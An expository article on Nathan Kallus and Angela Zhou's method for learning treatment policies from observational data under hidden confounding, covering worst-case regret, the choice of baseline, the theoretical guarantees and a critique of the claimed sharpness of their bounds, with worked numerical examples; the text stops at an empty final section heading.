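# Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou on learning treatment policies from observational data with hidden confounding

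## Hidden confounding and the case for not doing worse than current practice

Policy learning uses records of past decisions to develop a rule for future ones, such as which patients should get a drug or which customers should see an advertisement. The records usually come from ordinary practice, where people choose treatments for a reason, rather than from experiments. If doctors give a drug mostly to patients who look strong, the drug will seem more effective than it is, and the analyst can't directly correct for this if nobody recorded who looked strong. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor like this that influences both which treatment a person gets and how the person fares.

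Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou proposed a way to learn treatment rules from such records while allowing for hidden confounding. Stanford Data Science lists Kallus as an associate professor at Cornell Tech and a research director at Netflix; Zhou is an assistant professor at the University of Southern California's Marshall School of Business. They presented the method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) and extended it in the journal *Management Science* in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding* (2021). In both papers, they aim to find a rule that does no worse than an existing one under any hidden confounding up to a chosen strength.

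### What the records leave out

For each patient, the records contain characteristics X (such as age and blood pressure), the treatment T and an outcome Y. Kallus and Zhou treat the outcome as a loss, so lower is better. Each patient has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the loss with the drug, and Y(0), the loss without it. The recorded outcome is one of these, and no one can observe both for the same patient.

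A policy π assigns a probability of treatment to each set of recorded characteristics. Its value is the average loss it would produce across the population, V(π) = E[π(X)Y(1) + (1 − π(X))Y(0)]. Its regret is its value minus that of a baseline policy π0, often "treat no one", so a negative regret means the policy improves on the baseline.

V(π) is hard to estimate because the treated and untreated patients already differed before treatment. Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) is a standard correction. The analyst estimates each patient's propensity, which is the probability of getting the treatment, from the recorded characteristics, then weights each patient by one over the probability of the treatment they received. If one in four patients of a certain kind gets the drug, each treated patient of that kind counts four times, to represent the three untreated patients as well.

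This works if treatment was as good as random among patients with the same recorded characteristics, an assumption called unconfoundedness. An invented example shows what can happen when this assumption fails.

Suppose a study has 200 patients. Without treatment, the 100 mild cases would each have a loss of 2, and the 100 severe cases would each have a loss of 10. The drug harms every patient by adding 1 to their loss. Doctors can see how ill a patient is but do not record it, and they give the drug to 80 of the mild patients and 20 of the severe ones.

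| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 patients, loss 3 | 20 patients, loss 2 |
| Severe | 20 patients, loss 11 | 80 patients, loss 10 |
| Average loss in the records | 4.6 | 8.4 |

The drug appears to lower the loss by 3.8. IPW does not help, because the data do not record severity and all 200 patients look alike. Half of them got the drug, so the estimated propensity is one half for everyone, every weight is 2, and the weighted averages are again 4.6 and 8.4. An analyst who trusts these averages will treat everyone, and the true average loss will be 7, compared with 6 if nobody got the drug.

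The error comes from using the nominal propensity of one half, which is the probability of treatment given only the recorded data. The true propensity also accounts for the hidden factor, and here it is 0.8 for mild patients and 0.2 for severe ones. Weighting by the true propensities gives exactly 7 and 6, but this requires knowing each patient's severity, which the data don't include.

The analyst could not have found the mistake by studying the records more closely, because a very different hospital could have produced records that look just the same. Suppose doctors there toss a coin to decide who gets the drug. With it, 80% of patients would have a loss of 3 and 20% a loss of 11; without it, 20% would have a loss of 2 and 80% a loss of 10. Unconfoundedness holds at this hospital and the drug reduces the average loss by 3.8, whereas at the first hospital unconfoundedness fails and the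 drug does harm. The two hospitals differ only in potential outcomes that nobody observes. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which do not. Hidden confounding is an identification problem, so data from a million patients at the first hospital would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong answer, 3.8.

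### The argument for caution

Kallus and Zhou argue that if data were free of confounding, the analyst would know it, because the data would come from a randomised trial or from a system that logged its own random choices. They conclude that "any data whose unconfoundedness is uncertain must be confounded to some extent". This doesn't strictly follow, since the data could happen to record every relevant factor behind doctors' choices. But that would be a remarkable coincidence, so the presumption seems right as a default. It doesn't establish how much confounding there is, which matters because a trace may change no decision, while a lot can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. The analyst must therefore set a limit, called Γ. It equals 1 when there is no hidden confounding and grows as the analyst allows for more.

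The direction of the error is just as uncertain. In the extended paper Kallus and Zhou note that a drug looks weaker than it is if doctors prescribe it to sicker patients, and looks good for everyone if doctors correctly reserve it for those who benefit most. An analyst therefore can't just lower every estimate to be safe. Richer data help, and electronic medical records capture far more of the reasons for a doctor's decision than insurance claims do, but some reasons always go unrecorded. Kallus and Zhou also cite an example from commerce, a randomised trial of search advertising at eBay. It showed that the effectiveness found in earlier studies of users' searches was spurious; those studies had not accounted for customers' loyalty or intention to buy. Their main medical example is hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies had suggested that it protected against heart disease, but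 a trial found harm.

Kallus and Zhou argue that a policy that might do more harm than the current standard of care is an unacceptable replacement for it, and that an algorithm that might produce such a policy is "unusable in medical and other sensitive settings". They present this as obvious but also give practical reasons. The standard of care usually rests on earlier evidence, a new treatment may be toxic, and practitioners look for strong evidence before they depart from the default.

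Taken literally, though, the demand would also disqualify Kallus and Zhou's own method. They concede that an analyst who knows nothing about the hidden factor should put no limit on Γ, and that there is then "no hope for strictly safe improvement". They can offer a policy that is safe only against confounding of a strength someone has judged plausible, which is a weaker but more sensible standard than the one they announce.

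Kallus and Zhou's most useful claim is that an analyst can find a reliable improvement without knowing each person's treatment effect. Suppose the analyst knows only that a drug changes the average loss by between −4 and −1 among patients under sixty, and by between −3 and +2 among older patients. The rule "treat only those under sixty" is then sure to beat "treat no one", by an average of at least 1 per patient treated. Earlier methods for policy learning needed a single correct figure for every group, which hidden confounding rules out, whereas Kallus and Zhou need only enough information to determine the sign of the regret.

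### Where the idea came from

Decision theorists had long studied choices where the data leave several possibilities open. Manski's preferred criterion is minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Kallus and Zhou also minimise maximum regret, but they measure it against a baseline policy, such as current practice, and this changes the policy they choose.

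Suppose a new drug would either lower the average loss by 3 or raise it by 1, compared with no treatment, and we cannot tell which from the data. Let a be the share of patients who get it. Kallus and Zhou measure regret against a baseline policy, here "treat no one", so regret is −3a if the drug works and a if it harms. The worst case is a, which is smallest at zero, so nobody gets the drug. Manski measures regret against the policy that would have been best. If the drug works, that policy is to treat everyone, and regret is 3(1 − a). If it harms, regret is again a. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at a = 3/4, so three quarters of the patients get the drug.

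A second difference is that the limit Γ narrows the range of possibilities. Kallus and Zhou describe Manski's earlier treatment rules as highly conservative, because those rules allow for arbitrary confounding and don't use what the recorded characteristics reveal about who gets treated.

The baseline came from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that lets the user set a performance floor and a tolerated error rate, such as 5%. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to search for a promising policy and the rest to test it. If the policy fails the test, the algorithm returns no policy.

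Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, came closer to what Kallus and Zhou would do. They assumed an imperfect model of how a system responds to decisions, with known bounds on its errors, and looked for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the baseline across all models within those bounds. They compared the two policies within each model. A cruder test would compare the new policy's worst result with the baseline's best, which may come from different models, and they point out that even the baseline can fail this test against itself. They also show that choosing between actions at random can help. In one of their examples, action A beats the baseline by 1 under one model and ties with it under another, while action B does the reverse. A coin toss between them guarantees an improvement of one half on average,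 although neither action guarantees any improvement alone.

Neither paper deals with hidden confounding. Thomas and colleagues label every record with the policy that generated it, so the true propensities are known and only sampling error remains. Petrik and colleagues take the bounds on their model's errors as given. Kallus and Zhou credit this work with inspiring their method's name, though their summary swaps the two papers' techniques. Their own contribution was to treat the propensities as uncertain, and a larger sample cannot remove that uncertainty.

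### Is caution the right default?

Such a rule could preserve bad practice as easily as good practice. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that in a large class of problems, a policy maker who maximises worst-case welfare will keep the status quo regardless of the data. The result does not carry over directly to Kallus and Zhou, because the theorem takes the worst case over every possible state of the world, a set fixed before any data arrive, whereas they consider only confounding that is compatible with the data in hand. Strong enough evidence can therefore lead their method to depart from current practice. But when the evidence leaves the sign of the effect open, their method tends towards the baseline, and in the hormone therapy experiments it did worse than a naive method when treatment was good for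 almost everyone.

Keeping current practice also has a drawback that isn't visible in any single decision. Manski observes in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that deferring to the status quo can stop a society from learning the merits of innovations. A hospital that never gives a drug, for example, collects no records of its effects.

The analyst chooses the baseline, so one who has grounds to think current practice is poor need not defer to it. Kallus and Zhou suggest using the standard of care, clinical guidelines that already vary treatment by patient, or, where a reliable estimate of the average effect exists, whichever single treatment that estimate favours. They even allow a coin toss as the "agnostic extreme". This choice helps only if there are grounds to doubt current practice. Favouring the baseline makes sense when it has better evidence behind it than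 the alternative does, and less sense when it rests on habit.

A less obvious limit is that the baseline in both papers depends only on recorded characteristics, while the doctors who produced the records could see more. Suppose a drug lowers the loss of severe patients by 5 and raises that of mild patients by 1, the two groups are equal in size, and severity is again missing from the file. Doctors who treat only the severe patients lower the average loss by 2.5, while treating everyone lowers it by 2. Treating everyone therefore beats the baseline "treat no one" but is worse than what the doctors were doing. The promise of doing no worse than current practice covers only a standard of care defined by the recorded characteristics, and the doctors' judgement may be better than that.

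Withholding a good treatment also does harm, and Manski raises this as a criticism of medical statistics in general. Trials conventionally limit the chance of adopting a useless innovation to 5% but accept a 10–20% chance of passing over a useful one. Manski finds no reason in the theory of testing for a clinician who cares about patients to tolerate more of the second error, or to ignore how much harm each error does. In the example of the drug that might lower the loss by 3 or raise it by 1, the possible harm from withholding it is three times the possible harm from giving it to everyone.

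Defenders of the asymmetry can appeal to "first, do no harm". In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) read the principle as implying that causing the death of a patient who would have lived untreated is worse than withholding a treatment that would have saved one. Kallus and Zhou can't simply adopt this reading, because their loss is an average that counts the two deaths equally. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) disputes defining Hippocratic harm by comparison with an outcome nobody can observe, and points to a tradition that ties the duty to avoid harm to a due standard of care. That tradition suits Kallus and Zhou better when their baseline is the standard of care. But due care also includes giving treatments that work, so the principle doesn't justify waiting indefinitely.

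Minimax regret has drawbacks too. When the data leave enough uncertainty, Montiel Olea and colleagues find infinitely many rules that are optimal by that criterion, and all of them sometimes randomise the recommendation, which a health service may be unable to do. They also prove that in their setting every decision rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. If that also holds here, the choice between Manski's benchmark and Kallus and Zhou's is not purely mathematical, and depends on whether the people responsible are accountable only for harm they introduce or for all the harm they could have prevented. For drug approval, Manski has proposed expanding the use of a new drug as the evidence for it strengthens. This limits the harm from adopting a bad drug or withholding a good one, and allows more evidence to be collected.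 Where an institution can manage it, this approach looks better than outright refusal.

The last objection is that "no worse" describes an average, so a policy can meet that standard and still harm many people. If an experiment finds that half of users stay with a service under the old design and half under the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half the users and driven away the other half. Kallus himself raised this problem four years after the first paper. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that even a perfect randomised experiment cannot in general tell such cases apart, because the fraction harmed depends on both potential outcomes of the same person. If each user's two outcomes were independent coin flips, the average effect would be zero and a quarter of users would be worse off.

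The data do set limits on that fraction. For a good outcome that either happens or does not, let μ0 and μ1 be its probabilities under the old and the new option among people with given characteristics. The fraction harmed by switching everyone is at most the average of the smaller of μ0 and 1 − μ1. If both probabilities are one half for everyone, the limit is 50%. If the records instead split the users into two equal groups, one that stays 90% of the time under either design and one that stays 10% of the time, the overall rate is still one half, but the limit falls to 10%. More detailed records can therefore give some reassurance about individuals, though Kallus's bounds assume unconfoundedness, an assumption the earlier work was designed to avoid.

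No method could guarantee from such data that nobody will be harmed, so it is hard to fault Kallus and Zhou for not guaranteeing it. A cap on harm is a weaker requirement. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) regard a demand for no individual harm as often unrealistic, and instead maximise the average benefit of changing an existing policy while keeping the worst-case individual harm below a set level. They discuss a much-debated example in which a treatment cuts deaths by 28 percentage points among both women and men, but saves 28% of the women and kills none, while saving 49% of the men and killing 21%. A rule based on average effects would treat the two groups alike. If there were not enough treatment for everyone, Scauda and colleagues would give it to the women first, and their method similarly ranks groups by expected gain divided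 by worst-case harm. The method assumes that the distribution of outcomes under each treatment is known, for instance from randomised trials. With hidden confounding those distributions are also uncertain, and any cap on individual harm would have to allow for that.

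## How the method finds and minimises the worst-case regret

For any policy, Kallus and Zhou compute the largest regret compatible with the observational data and with hidden confounding of strength Γ. They then search for the policy that minimises this worst-case regret. The regret calculation is exact and fast, but the search can miss the best policy.

### From odds to weights

The limit Γ applies to the odds of treatment. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2), and a probability of one half means odds of 1. Let p be the nominal propensity of the treatment a patient received and q the true one. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, assumes for every patient that

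1/Γ ≤ [q/(1 − q)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)] ≤ Γ.

In the invented study of 200 patients, the nominal odds of getting the drug are 1 for everyone, but the true odds are 4 for mild cases and 1/4 for severe ones, so the condition holds if Γ is at least 4.

IPW needs weights, so the next step is to turn the limit on odds into a limit on weights. The nominal weight is W = 1/p, and W − 1 equals (1 − p)/p, the odds against the treatment the patient received. In the same way, the true weight minus 1 gives the true odds against it. These two odds differ by at most a factor Γ, so the true weight must lie between

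a = 1 + (W − 1)/Γ and b = 1 + Γ(W − 1).

At Γ = 1, both limits equal W. As Γ increases, a falls towards 1 and b grows without bound. The range is widest for patients who received a treatment they were unlikely to get. At Γ = 2, a patient whose treatment had a nominal probability of 90% has a true weight between 1.06 and 1.22. For a nominal probability of 5%, the true weight is between 10.5 and 39, so a few such patients can dominate the result.

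The model does not restrict how strongly the hidden factor affects the outcome. A factor that doubles the odds of treatment might determine whether a patient lives or might hardly matter, and the method calculates the worst case using the more damaging possibility. The analyst does not have to name the factor, because *Minimax-Optimal Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding* defines the true propensity by conditioning on the patient's potential outcome, which covers any hidden factor that affects the outcome.

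Values of Γ from other studies may not be comparable, because an older model by Paul Rosenbaum uses the same letter for a different odds ratio. Rosenbaum's model limits the ratio between the treatment odds of two patients with the same recorded characteristics, whereas Tan's limits the ratio between each patient's true and nominal odds. The 200-patient study has a Γ of 4 in Tan's model and 16 in Rosenbaum's.

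### Why the weights need normalising

Suppose for a moment that the analyst knows the true weights. Give each patient a score r = (π − π0)Y, where π and π0 are the probabilities that the new policy and the baseline assign to the treatment this patient actually received. If the new policy is "treat everyone" and the baseline is "treat no one", a treated patient scores Y and an untreated patient scores −Y. A patient for whom the two policies agree scores zero. The estimated regret is the weighted average score of the treated plus the weighted average score of the untreated:

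R = (Σ W r ÷ Σ W, over treated patients) + (Σ W r ÷ Σ W, over untreated patients).

Statisticians call this a Hájek estimate. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes little difference in a large sample when the weights are known, because the true weights in each group add up to roughly the number of patients in the whole study. When the weights are uncertain, the division can change which policy comes out best. Without it, the worst case would give weight b to every positive score and a to every negative one. In the example at Γ = 4, the 100 treated patients would count as 500 people and the 100 untreated as 125, although the study has only 200. The worst-case regret of treating everyone would be 6.25, compared with a true regret of 1. Kallus and Zhou normalise so that only confounding that changes patients' relative weights can raise a policy's worst-case regret.

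Their two papers normalise the weights differently. The 2018 version divides by the sum of all the weights in the sample, which still lets one treatment group outweigh the other. In the example it gives a worst-case regret of +0.53 at Γ = 2 and +4 at Γ = 4. It rejects the harmful drug at both settings, but partly for a bad reason, because its result depends on where the loss scale starts. Adding 10 to every patient's loss would raise the regret at Γ = 2 from 0.53 to 7.2, even though the drug's effect is unchanged. The journal version normalises within each treatment group, as in the formula above, so a constant added to every loss cancels out when the choice is between treating everyone and treating no one. This also lets the method handle more than two treatments. The figures from here on use the journal version.

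### Finding the worst weights

The analyst knows only that each weight lies between its a and its b. The worst-case regret is the largest value of R that weights within those limits can produce. The analyst can solve for each treatment group separately, by maximising Σ W r ÷ Σ W within the group. This is a linear-fractional programme, which maximises a ratio of two linear functions under linear constraints.

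A standard substitution makes the problem linear. Let ψ be one over the sum of the weights, and let w = ψW be each patient's share of the total. The task is now to maximise Σ w r, with the shares adding up to 1 and each share between ψa and ψb. Any linear-programming software can solve this, though a faster method exists.

Raising one patient's weight raises the weighted average only if that patient's score is above the average. So in the worst case, every patient with a score above the average has the highest weight allowed for that patient, b, and every patient below it has the lowest, a. To find where the cut-off falls, Kallus and Zhou sort the patients by score and look for the position that gives the largest average. They prove that as the cut-off moves up the list, the average rises to a single peak and then falls. A ternary search can therefore find the peak by comparing two positions,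 discarding the third of the list that cannot contain it, and repeating. Peter Aronow and Donald Lee had earlier solved the case in which all patients share the same limits.

In the example at Γ = 2, a is 1.5 and b is 3. Among the treated, 80 patients score 3 and 20 score 11. If the cut-off lies below or above both scores, all the patients have equal weights and the average is 4.6. If it lies between the scores, the average is (80 × 1.5 × 3 + 20 × 3 × 11) ÷ (80 × 1.5 + 20 × 3) = 5.67. Among the untreated, 80 patients score −10 and 20 score −2, and the same calculation gives −7.33. The worst-case regret of treating everyone is the sum of these two averages, which is −1.67 when calculated from the unrounded values.

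| Γ | a | b | Average loss if all are treated | Average loss if none are treated | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4.6 | 8.4 | −3.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 5.67 | 7.33 | −1.67 |
| 3.11 | 1.32 | 4.11 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 7 | 6 | +1 |

An analyst who sets Γ at 2 wrongly approves the drug, because even the worst case looks like an improvement, while one who sets it at 4 rejects it. At Γ = 4 the worst-case weights equal the true ones, 1.25 for treated mild patients and 5 for treated severe ones, so the worst-case regret equals the true regret. They match because the example's doctors chose whom to treat in the most misleading way that Γ = 4 allows. Usually the true regret would be lower than the worst case.

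### Why the target is regret and not loss

Ignoring the baseline and choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss would be simpler, but it does harm in the example. At Γ = 4, the worst-case loss is 7 if everyone gets the drug and 9.53 if nobody does, so the analyst would treat everyone, even though the true losses are 7 and 6. An analyst minimising worst-case loss would keep choosing the drug until Γ reached about 25.7, whereas one minimising worst-case regret would reject it once Γ reached 3.11.

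The figure of 9.53 comes from giving the highest possible weight to the untreated patients with a loss of 10. That is the most pessimistic view of withholding the drug, so it makes the drug look good by comparison. To find out whether the drug could do harm, the analyst needs a case in which patients would have done well without it. Calculating the worst-case regret finds that case, because it applies the same weights to both policies and chooses the weights that make the gap between them as unfavourable to the drug as possible. With those weights, the loss without treatment is 6.

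In *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, Cui (2021) compares several criteria for choosing a treatment when the data give only a range for its effect. The criteria all agree if the range shrinks to a point. Otherwise they can recommend different treatments, and Cui concludes that no single rule is optimal in every sense. In the 200-patient example at Γ = 4, the drug could lower the average loss by as much as 6.06 or raise it by as much as 1. A pessimist who looks only at worst-case loss would give it to everyone. So would someone who had to treat all or none and measured regret as Manski does, against the best possible policy. Someone using the criterion Cui labels "healthcare decision-making", which is based only on the worst-case gain over the control treatment, would withhold the drug. Kallus and Zhou's criterion leads to the same decision when the baseline is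 "treat no one".

Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that worst-case loss can also fail to give any guidance, because every decision rule is typically equally good by that standard when the results of both options are unknown and could be arbitrarily bad.

The choice of baseline, however, can change which policy the method recommends. If the weights were known, changing the baseline would shift every policy's regret by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged, but with worst-case weights the ranking can change. If the hospital's existing rule had been to treat everyone, stopping the drug would have a worst-case regret of 6.06 at Γ = 4, and the method would keep a drug that harms every patient. It would do so at any value of Γ. With the original baseline, the same records and the same limit of 4 lead to the opposite recommendation, which is right only because that baseline was already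 the better policy.

Later work has not settled on one target. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) mainly minimise worst-case loss and treat improvement over a baseline as an extension. Minimising worst-case loss would also mean giving the example's drug to everyone at Γ = 4, so an analyst with a sound standard of care to protect should use the extension.

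### Searching for a policy

The records in the example contain no patient characteristics, so a policy can only vary the share of patients who get the drug. The worst-case regret is proportional to that share, so the best choice is to treat everyone or no one, depending on Γ. Real records include patient characteristics, so a policy can treat patients differently. Kallus and Zhou mostly use logistic policies, which treat a patient with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(α + β·X))). The search must find α and one coefficient in β for each recorded characteristic in X.

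The method starts from some values of α and β and calculates every patient's score under that policy. It then finds the worst weights by sorting, as above. With those weights fixed, it calculates which small change in α and β would reduce the regret fastest and takes a step in that direction. The new policy has different scores and perhaps different worst weights, so the method repeats the calculation, taking smaller steps as the search goes on. This is a subgradient method, a version of gradient descent for functions with kinks. The worst-case regret has kinks where a small change in the policy moves a patient across the cut-off and the weight jumps from a to b.

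For fixed weights the regret is linear in the scores, so the worst-case regret, as the largest of many linear functions, is convex (bowl-shaped) in the scores. But the search adjusts α and β, which determine the scores through the curved logistic function, and the worst-case regret need not be convex in α and β. It can have several local minima, and the search may stop at one that isn't the lowest. Kallus and Zhou therefore run the search from 15 random starting points and keep the result with the lowest worst-case regret. If that regret is positive, they return the baseline.

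The papers differ in some details of the search. In 2018, Kallus and Zhou kept the best policy seen during a run, since a step does not always improve the policy. In the later version, they average the coefficients over the run, which works well for convex problems but is not guaranteed to do so here. They also add two safeguards for analysts who try increasing values of Γ. They use the policy found for one value as a starting point for the next, and they keep an earlier policy if it has a lower worst-case regret at the new Γ than the new policy does.

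Hess and colleagues call this procedure unstable because it relies on inverse propensity weights, and they replace the inner maximisation with a formula. Their complaint about the weights is fair, because the limits become wide for patients with rare treatments. But sorting solves the inner maximisation exactly for the sample, so that step is not the weak point. An analyst can calculate the worst-case regret of any policy the search returns, even if the search was poor. Apart from sampling error, a failed search therefore misses some possible improvement but does not make a harmful policy look safe.

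For decision trees, Kallus and Zhou solve a single minimisation instead of searching step by step. A tree sorts patients by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over sixty, and gives everyone in the same final group the same probability of treatment. The search for the worst weights is a linear maximisation, so it has a companion minimisation, its dual, with the same optimal value. Replacing the search with its dual turns the whole task into one minimisation. The tree's questions enter as variables that must be 0 or 1, which makes the problem a mixed-integer linear programme, and a solver that runs to completion finds the best tree of a given depth. To give the solver a good start, they first grow a tree greedily, starting with the same treatment for everyone and adding whichever split most reduces the worst-case regret. Trees are easier for a clinician to read than a list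 of coefficients, but mixed-integer programmes can take very long to solve on large datasets.

### When confounding affects only some patients

So far the worst case has allowed every patient's weight to reach its limit at once. That may be realistic when patients choose their own treatment, but in other settings hidden confounding may be a concern only for some patients, such as a subgroup with an unrecorded risk factor. For these settings, Kallus and Zhou offer a budgeted variant, which keeps each patient's limits a and b and also caps the average distance between the true and nominal weights in each treatment group at Λ. They suggest setting Λ to a fraction ρ of what that average would be if every weight moved to its farther limit. The worst-case calculation is still a linear programme, but it now needs a general solver because the sorting shortcut no longer works.

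A smaller budget makes the method less cautious, but it can rule out the true weights. In the example, at Γ = 4, the farther limit is b = 5, which is 3 away from the nominal weight of 2, so ρ = 0.5 sets the cap at 1.5. The true weights are on average 1.2 away from the nominal ones, and they are also the worst-case weights, so the cap has no effect and the worst-case regret stays at +1. With ρ = 0.25 the cap falls to 0.75, which rules out the true weights. The worst-case regret becomes −0.47, and the analyst approves the harmful drug despite having chosen the correct Γ. The cap allows the true weights only if ρ is at least 0.4, which the analyst cannot learn from the records.

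## What the guarantee promises and how tight the bound is

The policy that looks best in one sample of patients may, by chance, look better than it really is, so a guarantee has to account for sampling error as well as hidden confounding.

### The improvement theorem

Let R(π) be a policy's true regret and R̂(π) the worst-case regret calculated from n patients. In their 2018 paper, Kallus and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class being searched satisfies

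R(π) ≤ R̂(π) + 2M + (C/ν)√(8 log(5/δ)/n).

Here δ is the risk of error the analyst accepts, and M measures the complexity of the policy class. Every loss must lie between −C and C, with C at least 1. Every true propensity must lie between ν and 1 − ν. This condition, called overlap, means that no kind of patient always or never gets the drug. Γ must be large enough for the limits a and b to contain every patient's true weight. The theorem also requires at least log(5/δ)/(2ν²) patients, which is 231 if ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

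To calculate M, each patient is given a random label of +1 or −1, which is multiplied by their probability of treatment under a policy, and the results are averaged across patients. M is the furthest any policy in the class can take this average from zero, averaged over all possible labellings. If the class contains only "treat everyone" and "treat no one", M is about 0.008 for 10,000 patients. If a policy could set each patient's treatment separately, it could match any labels, and M would stay near one half however large the sample. For logistic policies and trees of limited depth, M shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

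The baseline's worst-case regret is zero, so if the policy class includes the baseline, the lowest worst-case regret in the class is at most zero. The true regret of the policy that attains this minimum is then at most the sum of the two sampling terms. If R̂(π) is negative enough to outweigh those terms, the policy improves on the baseline.

The sampling terms can be large. With C = 1, ν = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 patients, the last term is 0.61, while outcomes range only from −1 to 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 370,000 patients. The choice of ν = 0.1 is not extreme, because at Γ = 4 a patient with a nominal propensity of 30% may have a true one of 9.7%. In the 200-patient study, where C is 11 and ν is 0.2, the term is 23.6, which is larger than any difference between the losses reported there.

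These figures overstate the usual sampling error because the theorem has to hold for every distribution of losses that meets its conditions. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients were randomly assigned a drug, the standard error of a simple comparison of averages would be at most about 0.03 on the same scale. The theorem is more useful for showing that the error shrinks with more data than for estimating its size in a particular study.

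The 2018 formula also seems to lack a factor. If an analyst measures loss in days instead of weeks, every term grows sevenfold except the complexity term, 2M. Small enough units would therefore make complexity negligible. That can't be right, because an analyst who uses a policy class flexible enough to fit each patient separately will find improvements that aren't real. In the journal version, Kallus and Zhou fix this by multiplying the complexity term by the limit on losses and dividing it by ν. They don't give a value for the constant that measures complexity, so an analyst can't calculate an exact margin of error from the newer formula.

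### Convergence to the best worst case

A method that always returned the baseline would also satisfy the improvement theorem, so the journal version adds a second result about how much improvement the method finds. As the sample grows, the learned policy's worst-case regret in the whole population approaches the lowest that any policy in the class can achieve, which is what "minimax-optimal" in the title means.

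Each patient's weight can be anything between a and b, so the weights could fit the noise in the sample, and the sample's worst case might never converge to the population's. Kallus and Zhou avoid this by showing that only a small family of weights matters. For any policy, the worst-case weights rise with the patient's score r, moving from a towards b. If two patients have scores of 1 and 2, a cut-off on the score can select both, neither, or only the patient with the higher score, but never only the one with the lower score. Weights that rise with the score are restricted in a similar way, so they can't fit noise freely. The scores also depend on the policy, so the policy class must be limited too. The relevant measure of its flexibility is at most 11 for logistic policies with two treatments and ten recorded characteristics.

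With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most

36(12 + 1/ν)[CK + (Γ − 1/Γ)(K + C + m)/ν]√(log(15m/δ)/n),

where m is the number of treatments and K depends on the policy class. This is useful only as a statement about the long run. With two treatments, Γ = 4 and the earlier values of C, ν, δ and n, the limit is above 2,000 even if K is zero. Bringing it down to 1 would take about 50 billion patients. The budgeted variant has a similar guarantee with an even larger constant.

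Both results at first assume that the analyst knows the nominal propensities. In an observational study the analyst must estimate them, which changes a policy's worst-case regret by at most 2C(Γ + 1/Γ) times the average error in the nominal weights. At Γ = 4 and C = 1, an average error of 0.1 could shift the regret by up to 0.85, and the guarantees must allow for twice that. The error shrinks toward zero with more data if the propensity model is right. The errors of flexible machine-learning models usually shrink more slowly than 1/√n, so they can become the largest term in the guarantee.

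### Is the bound sharp?

Kallus and Zhou state that their range of possible regrets is sharp, meaning that some distribution consistent with the data and with Γ comes arbitrarily close to each end. An example with two equal strata, such as younger and older patients, shows that this is wrong. Half of each stratum gets the drug. The treated patients all have a loss of 0 in the first stratum and 10 in the second.

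At Γ = 4, every weight can be between 1.25 and 5. The method gives a weight of 5 to the treated patients with a loss of 10 and 1.25 to those with a loss of 0, so its upper bound on the average loss if everyone is treated is 50/6.25 = 8. With a finite Γ, though, every kind of patient has some chance of treatment. If some patients in the first stratum would do badly on the drug, a large sample would include treated patients like them, and it contains none. The average loss under treatment must therefore be 0 in the first stratum and 10 in the second, which makes the sharp bound 5.

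The method misses this because it lets one stratum count for more than its share of the population. Within any group of similar patients, the treated patients have to represent the whole group, so their true weights must average to the nominal weight, which here is 2. The method applies this condition only across all treated patients together, and only by rescaling the weights. Its weights of 5 and 1.25 average 3.125, so dividing by their sum in effect turns them into 3.2 and 0.8, and a weight of 0.8 would mean an impossible treatment probability of 125%.

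In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in general terms. They credit the statisticians Jacob Dorn and Kevin Guo with showing that sharp bounds on treatment effects require the weights to average correctly within each group of similar patients. Kallus later worked with Dorn and Guo on sharp bounds. The sharpness result in the 2021 paper's preprint establishes only that the possible regrets fill the whole interval as the weights vary within the limits the method sets, not that those weights fit the data.

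The looseness of the bound can change which policy the method recommends. Suppose the untreated patients have losses of 1 in the first stratum and 11 in the second. The drug then lowers everyone's loss by exactly 1, and the data are enough to prove it at any finite Γ. Yet at Γ = 4 the method gives "treat everyone" a worst-case regret of +5. If the policy can differ by stratum, the method recommends treating everyone in the first stratum and only one in eleven patients in the second, with a worst-case regret of −0.27.

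| Example | Quantity | The method's limit | Sharp limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strata, Γ = 4 | Highest average loss if all are treated | 8 | 5 |
| Two strata, Γ = 4 | Worst-case regret of treating everyone | +5 | −1 |
| 200 patients, Γ = 2 | Worst-case regret of treating everyone | −1.67 | −2.2 |
| 200 patients, Γ = 4 | Worst-case regret of treating everyone | +1 | +1 |
| 200 patients, Γ = 4 | Highest average loss if none are treated | 9.53 | 9 |

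The 200-patient study has no recorded patient characteristics, so its small gaps come from the rescaling alone. An analyst using the method would reject the drug once Γ passed 3.11, while one using the sharp limits would reject it once Γ passed 3.38.

The improvement theorem still holds. The method covers every set of weights that fits the data, along with some that don't, so its worst-case regret is still a valid upper limit. The claim of minimax optimality is weaker than it sounds, because the worst case that the learned policy is optimized against may come from weights that don't fit the data.

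### The newer estimators

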